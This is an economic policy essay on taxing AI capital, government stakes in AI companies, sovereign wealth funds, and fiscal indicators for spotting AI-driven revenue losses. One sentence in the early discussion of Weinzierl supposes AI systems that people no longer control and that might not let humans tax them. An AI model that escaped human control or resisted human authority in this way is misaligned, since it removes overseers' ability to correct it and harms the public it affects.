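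The best tax rate on AI capital balances revenue now against revenue later, because capital taken in tax can no longer grow. In the simplest version of the model, the yearly rate should equal the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4 percent. Suppose AI capital grows 20 percent a year before tax, from 100 to 120 in the first year. A 4 percent tax then collects 4.8 and leaves 115.2 to grow, while a 20 percent tax collects 24 and leaves 96, less than there was at the start. From the tenth year on, the 4 percent tax collects more each year.

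The 4 percent result depends on how willing people are to delay consumption. Korinek and Lockwood get about 11 percent with the same growth but a stronger preference for steady consumption. They think the corporate income tax could be a starting point, because it already applies to legal entities that aren't people. But it would have to be redesigned, since the current tax largely exempts the normal return.

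Weinzierl doubts that this stage calls for a new theory. If people still control AI, they will be so rich that a little less investment hardly matters, and most countries already tax dividends and profits. Weinzierl thinks they do so partly because it makes the economic system seem legitimate, a benefit that standard tax theory leaves out. If people no longer control AI, it is unclear why the AI would let them tax it. This objection about control is a serious problem for the version with independent AI systems, but not for the one with a few very rich human owners.

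### Proposals and laws in 2026

In April, OpenAI published a list of policies that would shift taxes "toward capital and AI-driven gains", according to its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), the full paper mentions higher taxes on top capital gains and corporate income, measures aimed at lasting AI-driven returns, and taxes "related to automated labor". OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The paper gives no rates or method of collection, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets* points out, so no ministry could estimate how much the taxes would raise. PYMNTS adds that Anthropic's policy research listed similar taxes in October 2025 and acknowledged that they would reduce Anthropic's own revenue.

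In the RAND brief published in November, Wenger looks for changes to the existing tax code that would both encourage companies to employ people and replace wage taxes with revenue that doesn't depend on pay. A token tax could do both for a while. A consumption tax does only the second, but using the proceeds to cut payroll taxes would also encourage employment.

The Tax Foundation considers it a mistake to design taxes around extreme AI scenarios and prefers reforms that make sense whatever happens. In its podcast *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?*, its analysts favour deductions for retraining and taxes based on consumption, and say that the AI taxes proposed by Senators Bernie Sanders and Mark Kelly could backfire. ITIF doesn't expect wages to collapse and sees no need to prepare the tax system for that. Closing tax reliefs or introducing a small consumption tax would raise money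 even if AI displaced nobody, so neither argument counts against these measures.

Few of the American proposals had become law by July, when Faivre and Cen reviewed them. Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, and Ohio and Utah moved to limit data-centre incentives or attach conditions to them. Taxes on electricity use can help pay for power grids, but a data centre's electricity use is a poor guide to how many workers its AI replaces. In Congress, Kelly has proposed a fund for workers and infrastructure, financed by technology companies, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes account of energy use. These ideas could pass with fewer votes than most AI regulation, because tax bills need only a simple majority in the Senate under budget reconciliation. Sanders's bill would impose a one-time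 tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public wealth fund.

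## Public ownership of AI companies and other capital

A government can become a part owner of companies instead of taxing their owners more heavily. The two options are similar. If a company earns $100 million and pays all of it out, a 21 percent profit tax brings the government $21 million. Without the tax, a 21 percent silent stake, meaning shares without votes, would bring in the same amount. Dynan and colleagues describe a government that taxes profits as already holding an implicit stake in businesses.

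### What the government pays for its share

The resemblance extends to costs, because with the immediate deduction described in the fifth section, the government in effect puts up 21 percent of an investment and later collects 21 percent of the proceeds. With an actual stake, the government's gain depends on how it gets the shares. The table below assumes a project that costs $100 million and that investors soon value at $150 million before tax.

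| How the government gets 21 percent | What it pays | What its share is worth | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit tax with an immediate deduction | $21 million | $31.5 million | $10.5 million |
| It buys shares at the market price | $31.5 million | $31.5 million | None |
| The company hands over shares | Nothing | $31.5 million | $31.5 million |

Buying shares is therefore a weak replacement for lost wage tax, because the sellers charge for the profits that everyone already expects.

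A government stake in a company is harder to avoid than a tax. If the company shifts profit to a foreign subsidiary, as described in the previous section, a government that owns 21 percent of the parent still has a claim on 21 percent of all the profit, because the parent owns the subsidiary. As Dynan and colleagues point out, companies avoid tax to leave more for their shareholders. But a stake brings in no cash until the company pays dividends or the government sells, and fast-growing companies often pay no dividends.

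A stake in a company can also be valuable years before the company owes income tax. Bearer-Friend and Polcz note in *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025) that technology companies often lose money for years before they pay any. The risk is that the shares collapse before the company makes a profit.

Dynan and colleagues expect a public stake to survive changes of government better than a tax rate, which a narrow majority in Congress can cut. Congress could also vote to sell the shares, but the public would at least receive the proceeds, while repealing a tax brings in nothing.

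### How large a fund would have to be

A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a government owns. Paying $1,000 a year to each of 340 million US residents would cost $340 billion a year. A fund that paid out 4 percent of its value each year would need to hold $8.5 trillion, or about 28 percent of GDP, to cover those payments. Covering the revenue lost in the 10 percent stress test would take a fund of $2.4 trillion with monopoly AI prices and $8.75 trillion with at-cost pricing. A UBI of $15,000 a year would take a fund of about $128 trillion.

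Norway set up its sovereign wealth fund in 1990 to invest its oil revenue. According to Prospect, the fund now manages well over $2 trillion, more than $390,000 per citizen, and owns over 2 percent of all European shares. A 4 percent payout would be about $15,600 per citizen. The Alaska Permanent Fund, which also invests oil money, has over $89 billion and paid every Alaskan $1,000 in 2025. Those payments took less than 1 percent of the fund, and most of what Alaska draws from it goes to public services.

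The US federal government runs a primary deficit and has no oil surplus to invest, so it would have to borrow, raise taxes or cut spending to buy shares. If it invested $300 billion a year and earned 5 percent after inflation, the fund would take about 18 years to reach $8.5 trillion, provided it paid nothing out in the meantime.

Norway's approach may suit countries that import AI better than it suits the United States. Those countries struggle to tax the profits of American AI companies, but a government fund can buy the companies' shares on the stock market. The fund has to pay the market price, since a foreign government can't easily make an American company hand over shares.

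### Buying shares with borrowed money

If the government borrowed the whole $8.5 trillion at 3.3 percent, roughly its current average interest rate, it would pay $280 billion a year in interest. That would leave $60 billion of the $340 billion payout, or about $175 per person. At 4 percent, interest would equal the whole payout. Federal debt would rise from 101 to about 129 percent of GDP, though the government would also own the shares.

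This is a bet with borrowed money, so the government comes out ahead only if the shares return more than the interest on the debt. If the shares fall by 40 percent, the fund is worth $5.1 trillion and the government still owes $8.5 trillion. Dynan and colleagues compare the strategy with what Japan's government has done in recent decades.

A government that buys shares with tax revenue avoids new debt, but it is still betting that the shares will return more than the interest on its existing debt, which it could have repaid with the same money. Repaying $1 trillion of debt at 3.3 percent interest saves $33 billion a year for certain. Investing that money in shares might earn $70 billion a year on average, but could lose hundreds of billions in a bad year.

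A budget office that counted the full $70 billion as revenue would show a gain of $37 billion a year, and Congress might spend it. Dynan and colleagues warn that such forecasts would make the budget look healthier than it is. The extra return compensates for risk, which taxpayers would bear. Shares also tend to fall in recessions, when tax revenue is already weak and more people need benefits. A cautious budget office would assume the shares earn no more than the interest on the debt, and count any extra only when it arrives.

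### A tax that companies pay in shares

Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose a one-time tax that generative AI companies would pay in newly issued shares. If a company with 100 million shares issues 25 million more to the government, the public owns 20 percent and the company keeps all its cash. The existing shareholders bear the cost, because their ownership of the business falls from 100 percent to 80 percent.

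Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in June 2026, is a much larger version. According to a summary of the bill, companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would hand over half of their equity. Those with other lines of business would have to separate them from AI. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares, and the fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) write in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that the bill took up a framework they had developed. In their original article, however, they did not envision a controlling stake.

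About seven in ten Americans surveyed in June supported the 50 percent transfer (Schena, 2026), but the bill was unlikely to become law, according to Mollenkamp's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

The summary estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, enough to pay everyone about $1,000 a year. People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank that defends public ownership, puts the transfer at just over $1 trillion, enough to pay each person about $150 a year. It counts only Anthropic, OpenAI and a company split off from Google to run its Gemini models. The bill also covers data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics, which probably explains most of the difference.

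Paying out 5 percent a year would be difficult if the companies paid no dividends. If the fund sold 5 percent of its shares each year, its stake would fall from 50 to about 30 percent after ten years, and the commission would lose much of its voting power. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest borrowing against the shares instead of trading them, but that would be another leveraged bet.

The summary also says that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses rather than the federal government. This is true only in that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. If the shares' value halved, the $1,000 payment would fall to $500.

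If the government owned half of the companies' shares, its budget would gain less than half of their profits, because it already taxes those profits. On $100 of profit above the normal return, it collects about $28 from companies and shareholders under current law. As half owner, it would collect $21 in corporate tax, $39.50 from its shares and about $3.50 in tax on the other shareholders, or $64 in total, a gain of $36.

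A one-time levy on existing companies can't discourage investments they have already made. But the Sanders bill would also apply to any new company whose AI sales reach $200 million. If the government took half of the one successful company in the previous section's ten-company example, investors would get back only $6 billion of the $10 billion they invested. They would need much larger successes to justify the same risks. A company with $199 million in AI sales would have a strong reason to stop growing or sell itself.

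Applying the levy to all companies would avoid having to define an AI company. Dynan and colleagues cite a proposal by Garman (2026) in which every firm would pay in proportion to its capital liabilities. Bearer-Friend and Polcz would leave the definition to the Treasury and have companies' tax filings checked against what they tell investors and customers. Chipmakers could also be liable if enough of their revenue came from AI companies.

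Any such levy would face a challenge in court. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect owners to argue that it is an unconstitutional taking of property. If the courts agreed, the government would have to pay market value for the shares, which would eliminate the levy's advantage. The LPE Project cites a precedent for taxes paid in goods, a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells.

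### Stakes by agreement

President Donald Trump prefers voluntary stakes. In August 2025 his administration converted $8.9 billion of unpaid grants to the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10 percent, with no votes or board seats. According to *Wind of change*, by the blogger betterthanrandom, the government paid $20.47 a share and the price had reached about $120 by June 2026. At that price the stake would be worth about $52 billion. Intel is one very successful investment, so its return is weak evidence of what a large fund would earn.

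OpenAI may give the government 5 percent of its shares, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), but in July the talks were at a very early stage. Investors valued the company at more than $850 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. A 5 percent stake would be worth about $43 billion, and paying out 4 percent of that each year would give each American $5 a year. Under one version of the plan, other large AI companies would contribute too, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would, according to Tom's Hardware.

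### Which companies to own, and who votes

The choice of companies depends on who profits from AI:

| Where AI's gains go | Fund that owns AI companies | Fund that owns the whole market |
|---|---|---|
| AI suppliers | Large gain | Smaller gain |
| Companies that use AI | Little gain | Large gain |
| Customers, through lower prices | Possible heavy loss | Little gain |

Owning the whole market is safer than owning only AI companies, because nobody knows whether AI suppliers or their customers will make the money. OpenAI has proposed a fund that would invest in both AI companies and the broader economy, according to The Decoder. But a fund limited to listed shares can miss years of growth in private companies. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Investing in private firms is more complicated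 and would produce some very public losses.

Norway separates financial investment from control. Its wealth fund spreads money across thousands of companies, while the state directly owns 67 percent of the energy company Equinor for strategic reasons. People's Policy Project points out that the Sanders plan is more like the Equinor stake than the fund.

Voting shares would let a government act on AI risks without waiting years for a new law or regulation. They would also create conflicts of interest. Axios notes that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit the release of the company's models. Competition policy poses the same problem, since cheaper AI helps customers but lowers the value of the public's shares.

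The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that both Sanders's and Trump's plans could lead to state control of AI. People's Policy Project replies that a president can already pressure private companies, and that Trump shut down Anthropic's Fable model without a government stake in the company. It adds that Trump has made little use of the government's existing stakes in 29 companies, worth about $27 billion. His most significant step was to stop U.S. Steel from closing a plant in Illinois. That record is only mildly reassuring, because control of the leading AI companies would be far more useful to a president than control of a steel plant.

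A passive fund avoids some of these problems by giving up its votes, though Dynan and colleagues note that a later government could restore them. Avi-Yonah (2026) argues that a levy paid in shares would be more democratically accountable because Congress would enact it.

### Individual accounts and voluntary pledges

The government could also give the shares to individuals, an idea called universal basic capital. Dynan and colleagues describe a strict version, in which each person holds a claim on a national fund but can't sell the claim and has to turn it into a pension in old age. In a looser version, young adults would receive shares in an index fund, which owns small pieces of many companies, and could sell them at any time. The looser version gives people more control, but someone who sold while unemployed would miss any later gains.

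Accounts that start at birth take decades to help, so a bookkeeper who loses her job in 2028 would get nothing from them. A $1,000 deposit for each of the roughly 3.6 million babies born in the United States each year would cost $3.6 billion annually. At 5 percent a year after inflation, each deposit would grow to about $2,400 by age 18 and $24,000 by age 65.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes making more people eligible for existing capital accounts and widening what the accounts can hold. Anthropic says they can currently hold only index funds, not a stake in AI companies. This overstates the restriction, because a broad US index fund already includes listed companies such as Microsoft and Google's owner, Alphabet, though not AI companies that haven't yet sold shares to the public.

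Under a windfall clause, a company promises in advance to share exceptionally high profits. If it pledged 10 percent of its annual profits above $300 billion and earned $400 billion, it would owe $10 billion, or about $29 per American. Korinek and Lockwood list windfall clauses among the policies to consider before AI displaces most labour, but name no company that has signed one. The closest proposal is OpenAI's possible gift of shares. This would be more dependable than a pledge because a company can't easily take back shares it has given away, whereas it can shift profits to stay below a threshold or try to abandon its promise once the sums become large.

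Anthropic has made no comparable offer of shares. The Sanders bill's summary says that Anthropic proposed national wealth funds with stakes in AI, but Anthropic presented the funds among several ideas that don't necessarily represent its position. Its later policy framework mentions sovereign wealth models only as a possible response to unprecedented unemployment.

### Buying before the gains arrive

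Today's share prices already reflect what investors expect from AI, which weakens the usual argument for buying early, that shares will cost more once AI's profits appear. Suppose a share will be worth $300 if AI transforms the economy and $100 if it doesn't, and investors put the chance of transformation at 20 percent. Ignoring interest and any reward for risk, the share costs $140 today. A government that buys it gains $160 if the transformation happens and loses $40 if it doesn't, so at those odds its average gain is zero.

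The better argument for public stakes is that they act as insurance. The $160 gain would come when wages, and the taxes on them, were falling, and the $40 loss when most people still had jobs. Korinek and Lockwood favour public stakes partly for this reason. The insurance fails if AI companies sell at cost, because the shares may then pay little just when the government loses the most tax revenue.

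A levy paid in shares gives the public the same 5 percent of a company whether a share costs $140 or $300, so the case for an early levy is political. Dynan and colleagues warn that some options may disappear as owners grow richer and gain influence, and shareholders would probably fight harder to keep 5 percent of a $3 trillion company than of a much smaller one.

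## What to watch, and whether to act before the losses appear

A government also has to decide when to act, and the early revenue losses would be hard to see. If the job losses in the 10 percent stress test were spread evenly over ten years and nobody found other work, each year's job losses would cost the US about 1 percent of its payroll tax revenue, or roughly $18 billion out of $1.8 trillion. Changes in tax law, share prices and payment dates routinely move federal receipts by more than that.

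### Six indicators

The table lists the indicators in roughly the order in which they would be likely to change.

| Indicator | What it shows | How late it arrives | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people's hiring | Whether employers still take on beginners | Weeks for surveys, months for studies of payroll records | High interest rates, or more people staying in education |
| Share of unemployed people who find work each month | Whether displaced workers are getting other jobs | About a week after the month ends | Counting people who give up looking as having found work |
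| Tax withheld from pay | Total pay, with extra weight on high earners | About a week after the month ends | Bonuses, pay in shares, extra paydays and tax cuts |
| Payroll tax as a share of GDP | Whether wages keep up with the economy | About a month after the quarter ends, with later corrections | Accounting changes, and pay above the Social Security maximum |
| Labour share | How income divides between work and capital | One to three months after the quarter ends, with revisions for years | Recessions, when profits often fall faster than wages |
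| Corporate tax as a share of profits | How much the government collects from the profits that replace wages | About two months after the quarter ends | New deductions, and profits that companies record abroad |

A combination of indicators might distinguish job loss caused by AI from an ordinary downturn, though no single one can. In a recession, hiring, tax withheld from wages, profits and GDP all weaken. If AI were replacing workers faster than they could find new jobs, hiring and withheld tax would weaken while profits and GDP kept growing.

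Monthly payroll tax figures are unreliable, though they seem the obvious ones to follow. When an employer sends in withheld tax, the Treasury can't tell how much is income tax and how much is payroll tax, so it divides the money using estimates and corrects them later, as the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) explains. In 2024 the Treasury moved $34 billion from income tax to payroll tax, nearly twice the yearly loss in the stress test.

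Something similar probably happened this June. Payroll tax was 5 percent higher than a year earlier over the eight months to May, but only 2.5 percent higher over the nine months to June, according to figures from Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). Over the same two periods, growth in individual income tax rose from 5 to 6.6 percent. The two taxes together grew by 5 percent in both periods, so the slowdown in payroll tax probably didn't reflect a sudden weakness in wages. It is safer to track the two taxes together, or total withheld tax, than payroll tax alone.

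Even withheld tax takes several months of data to show a trend. According to CBO, it was up by $74 billion over the seven months to April and by $103 billion over the eight months to May. May alone therefore added $29 billion, almost three times the earlier monthly average. An extra payday in a month can cause a jump like that.

Congress could also require companies to report layoffs related to AI. A bill from Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley would do this, but it has stalled in committee, according to The Center Square, a news service. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director who co-wrote the paper by Dynan and colleagues, told the news service in July that he generally favours collecting more data but that AI is hard to separate from other causes of job loss. Such reports would also miss jobs that companies leave unfilled because of AI.

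### What US receipts show

Federal receipts rose 3 percent to a record $5.40 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 (Burns, 2026, *US annual budget gap hits nearly $2 trillion, largest in 5 years*). The Treasury estimated the deficit at 6.2 percent of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32 trillion. Receipts were therefore just under 17 percent of GDP, down from 17.2 percent the year before.

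Wages don't seem to be the main reason for that fall. Net tariff revenue dropped by $22 billion after the Supreme Court struck down many of the tariffs, and corporate tax was $87 billion lower over the nine months to June. The eight-month figures in the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026) for May give more detail:

| Receipts, October to May | Change from a year earlier |
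|---|---|
| Tax withheld from pay | +4% |
| Income and payroll tax paid directly, before refunds | +9% |
| Corporate income tax | −30% |

Withheld tax is still growing, which the Congressional Budget Office attributes to rising wages and salaries. But tax paid directly, which includes tax on investment gains and business income, grew about twice as fast. A widening gap between the two would be an early sign that the government was depending less on pay and more on asset prices for revenue.

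CBO expects payroll tax revenue to fall from 5.8 percent of GDP in 2025 to 5.7 percent in 2026 and then stay there until 2036, so a drop to 5.7 percent would not be evidence of AI job loss. If a tenth of workers lost their jobs and none found other work, the share would fall to about 5.1 percent.

Full-year receipts, excluding tariffs, were about $50 billion higher than the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projected in February. The Republican-chaired House Budget Committee (2026) reported in August that CBO had raised its estimate of this revenue by the same amount. The committee credited the Republicans' 2025 tax law, but a rising stock market could have produced the same gain. CBO says the reasons receipts differed from its forecast will become clearer over the next two years as more data arrive. A ministry that waits for a full explanation will therefore wait about two years.

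A single month's federal receipts can easily mislead. *US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit* (Lawder 2026) reports that receipts in October 2026 were $35 billion, or 9 percent, lower than a year earlier. Customs revenue fell by $12 billion. Direct payments of individual tax fell by $29 billion because late payments from Californians affected by wildfires had inflated the October 2025 total. All other receipts rose by about $6 billion.

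### Whether profits really rose by 30 percent

The Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world’s fiscal crunch* (2026) states that American companies' pre-tax earnings grew by $1.2 trillion, or 30 percent, in a year, which implies a rise from $4 trillion to $5.2 trillion.

*AI and the profits boom* (Roberts, 2026) quotes lower official figures for the second quarter. Profits reached an annual rate of $4.3 trillion, up nearly 23 percent, which implies a gain of about $0.8 trillion. Half of that gain came in a single quarter. Part of the gap between the figures could come from later revisions, which can be large, or from the use of different official measures of profit, which treat depreciation and inventories differently. Profits have clearly grown much faster than wages, but 23 percent is the safer estimate of profit growth.

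The government has collected less from these larger profits. In the 12 months to June 2026, corporate tax receipts were $365 billion, or 8 to 9 percent of profits, down from about 13 percent in fiscal 2025. The main cause is the 2025 tax law, which lets companies deduct more of their investment at once. Some of the uncollected tax will arrive later, because a company that deducts the whole price of a server this year can't deduct it again next year. But receipts will stay low as long as companies keep increasing their investment, and many are now spending heavily on data centres.

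### How share prices can hide a weaker wage base

Rising share prices increase income tax revenue because investors owe tax when they sell at a gain and employees owe tax on pay they receive in shares. Suppose a state collects $70 of every $100 of income tax from ordinary wages and $30 from investment gains and share-based pay. If wage tax revenue falls by 3 percent while the rest rises by 20 percent, the total grows to $103.90, and the decline in wage tax is easy to miss. If revenue from investment gains and share-based pay then falls by half, the total drops to $85.90. Most of the shortfall from the original $100 would have occurred even with steady wages, but the state would also discover that its wage base had been shrinking.

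California is the clearest current case of this dependence. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state's lawmakers, reports in *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) that state income tax receipts have grown at twice their historical rate for three years because of investment gains and share-based pay among high earners. The office thinks the boom looks like a speculative bubble. The boom has hidden a gap between the state's revenue and its spending commitments, though the office doesn't claim that it is also hiding weaker wages. Webster (2026) reported in *California's AI revenue windfall masks structural deficits* that the office had already warned of the gap in May.

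The office forecasts a deficit of $2 billion in 2027–28 and much larger ones after that. If share prices peak at the end of this year and crash during 2027, annual deficits would exceed $30 billion. *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026) puts the deficit in that case at $35 billion by 2028–29. The state's reserves and borrowing capacity would not cover a gap that large, so lawmakers would almost certainly have to cut spending or raise taxes within a couple of years.

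To reduce this risk, the office deliberately forecasts less revenue than recent receipts suggest. State revenue has been running about $1.1 billion a month ahead of the budget since April. Sisney (2026), in *Taxes $7.7 billion ahead of forecast since April*, calculates that the gain would reach about $30 billion over three budget years if this continued, but the office counts on only about $11 billion. It wants any further gain to go into reserves or debt repayment. The state may therefore turn down spending it could have afforded. But permanent programmes need steadier funding than the stock market can support. The S&P 500 share index fell by almost 9 percent in one week in November, then regained about half of the loss within days.

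European governments can depend on temporary revenue too. Ireland expects to collect less from the global minimum tax in the longer term than it will next year, so committing all of next year's revenue from the tax to permanent spending would be risky. In countries that rely heavily on social contributions, such as Germany, those contributions are a better guide to the wage base than total receipts.

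### Waiting or acting

AI might never cause a large budget problem. Dynan and colleagues note that public resistance could slow its spread, or that AI could just replace older sources of productivity growth as they fade. They cite research showing that output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years, despite major new technologies. A government that waits can also design its policies for the problems that actually appear. If it acts too soon, it might tax business use of AI and needlessly push companies into more expensive methods.

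Waiting for job losses to appear is a problem because data take time to collect and interpret, and politicians then take time to agree. Dynan and colleagues point out that much of the policy debate about the China shock came only after the damage had become entrenched.

The stress test gives a rough estimate of what delay could cost. With at-cost AI pricing and no new jobs for displaced workers, the yearly revenue loss reaches $350 billion after ten years, growing by about $35 billion each year. If a new tax takes four years from the decision to the first full year of revenue, and then covers the whole loss, a government that decides immediately loses a total of $350 billion in the meantime. One that waits three years for clear evidence loses $980 billion. With monopoly pricing, the totals are $95 billion and $266 billion.

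Windfall Trust warns that governments that wait for proof of mass displacement may have only drastic options left, such as paying their bills by creating money, capital controls, austerity or default. The warning seems too pessimistic for the United States if displacement is gradual, because even $980 billion is about 3 percent of GDP spread over seven years. It is more plausible for a country that already struggles to borrow.

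The risk of acting early depends on the policy. A small consumption tax would do little harm if AI displaced very few workers, but a 70 percent tax on AI sales could do serious damage before it was repealed. Dynan and colleagues suggest starting with small policies that would be useful in several scenarios and that a government could expand quickly, such as a modernised version of Trade Adjustment Assistance and modest public purchases of shares. They don't estimate what these policies would cost if the worst scenarios never happened, but they think the amount might not be large.

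In the interview, Elmendorf gave priority to training and job placement, because the United States has needed both for decades. He would revive TAA and open it to people who lose their jobs for any reason. In 2021, its last full year, the programme served 107,454 workers with $633.6 million from Congress, about $5,900 per worker. At that rate, helping the 1.7 million people displaced each year in the gradual stress test would cost about $10 billion a year. Opening the programme to everyone who loses a job could cost several times as much, depending on how many people applied.

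Elmendorf told The Center Square that Congress is "definitely behind" on the budget effects of AI. He also warned against treating his paper's lower debt projections as a reason to relax. They hold only "if no actions are taken to respond to the disruptions", and he neither expects nor recommends inaction.

### Automatic triggers

A government can also pass a law now that takes effect only if things get worse. Dynan and colleagues suggest that a form of Trade Adjustment Assistance could start if unemployment stayed above a set level, and that the government could start buying stocks if capital's share of income rose above a set level. This avoids waiting for politicians to negotiate, but the result depends heavily on the choice of trigger.

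Suppose a law gives unemployed people 26 extra weeks of benefits once a trigger is met. AI makes jobs gradually harder to find, so the share of unemployed people who find work each month falls evenly from 25 to 18 percent over five years. About 1.09 percent of employed people lose their jobs each month. Using the formula from the third section, unemployment rises from 4.2 to 5.7 percent. Four possible triggers would work very differently:

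| Extra benefits start when | Date in this example |
|---|---|
| Unemployment reaches 8.5%, as in the Wyden bill | Never |
| Unemployment rises by 1 point within a year | Never |
| Unemployment reaches 5.5% | After about four and a half years |
| A quarter of newly unemployed people can expect to be out of work for more than 26 weeks | After about three years |

The rule based on a one-point rise would work well in a sudden recession, but in this scenario unemployment never rises by more than about 0.4 points in a year. The last rule starts earliest because it measures the problem that the extra benefits are meant to solve. A bookkeeper whose regular benefits ran out three and a half years into the scenario would get help under that rule but not under the 5.5 percent rule. With benefits of $500 a week and the final job-finding rate of 18 percent, the average person who used the extension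 would draw benefits for about 17 more weeks, or about $8,400 in total.

A trigger can also respond to the wrong event. If an ordinary recession triggers longer benefits, they do little harm, because jobs are scarce then too. A tax increase triggered by falling payroll tax revenue would do much more harm, since it would take money out of the economy during the downturn.

Share purchases have the opposite problem. Corporate profits rose from about 11 to 13 percent of GDP in the year to mid-2026. If a law had required a public fund to start buying shares when profits passed 13 percent, the fund would have started during what California's analysts consider a bubble. Using a three-year average would keep one exceptional quarter from triggering purchases, but if profits stayed at their new level, the purchases would start more than two years later.

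Unemployment is also a weak trigger because it can fall while employers are cutting jobs, as it did in November. The share of 25- to 54-year-olds who have a job is a better measure of a slow loss of work, because it falls when people lose their jobs even if they stop looking for another, and it is less affected by retirement.
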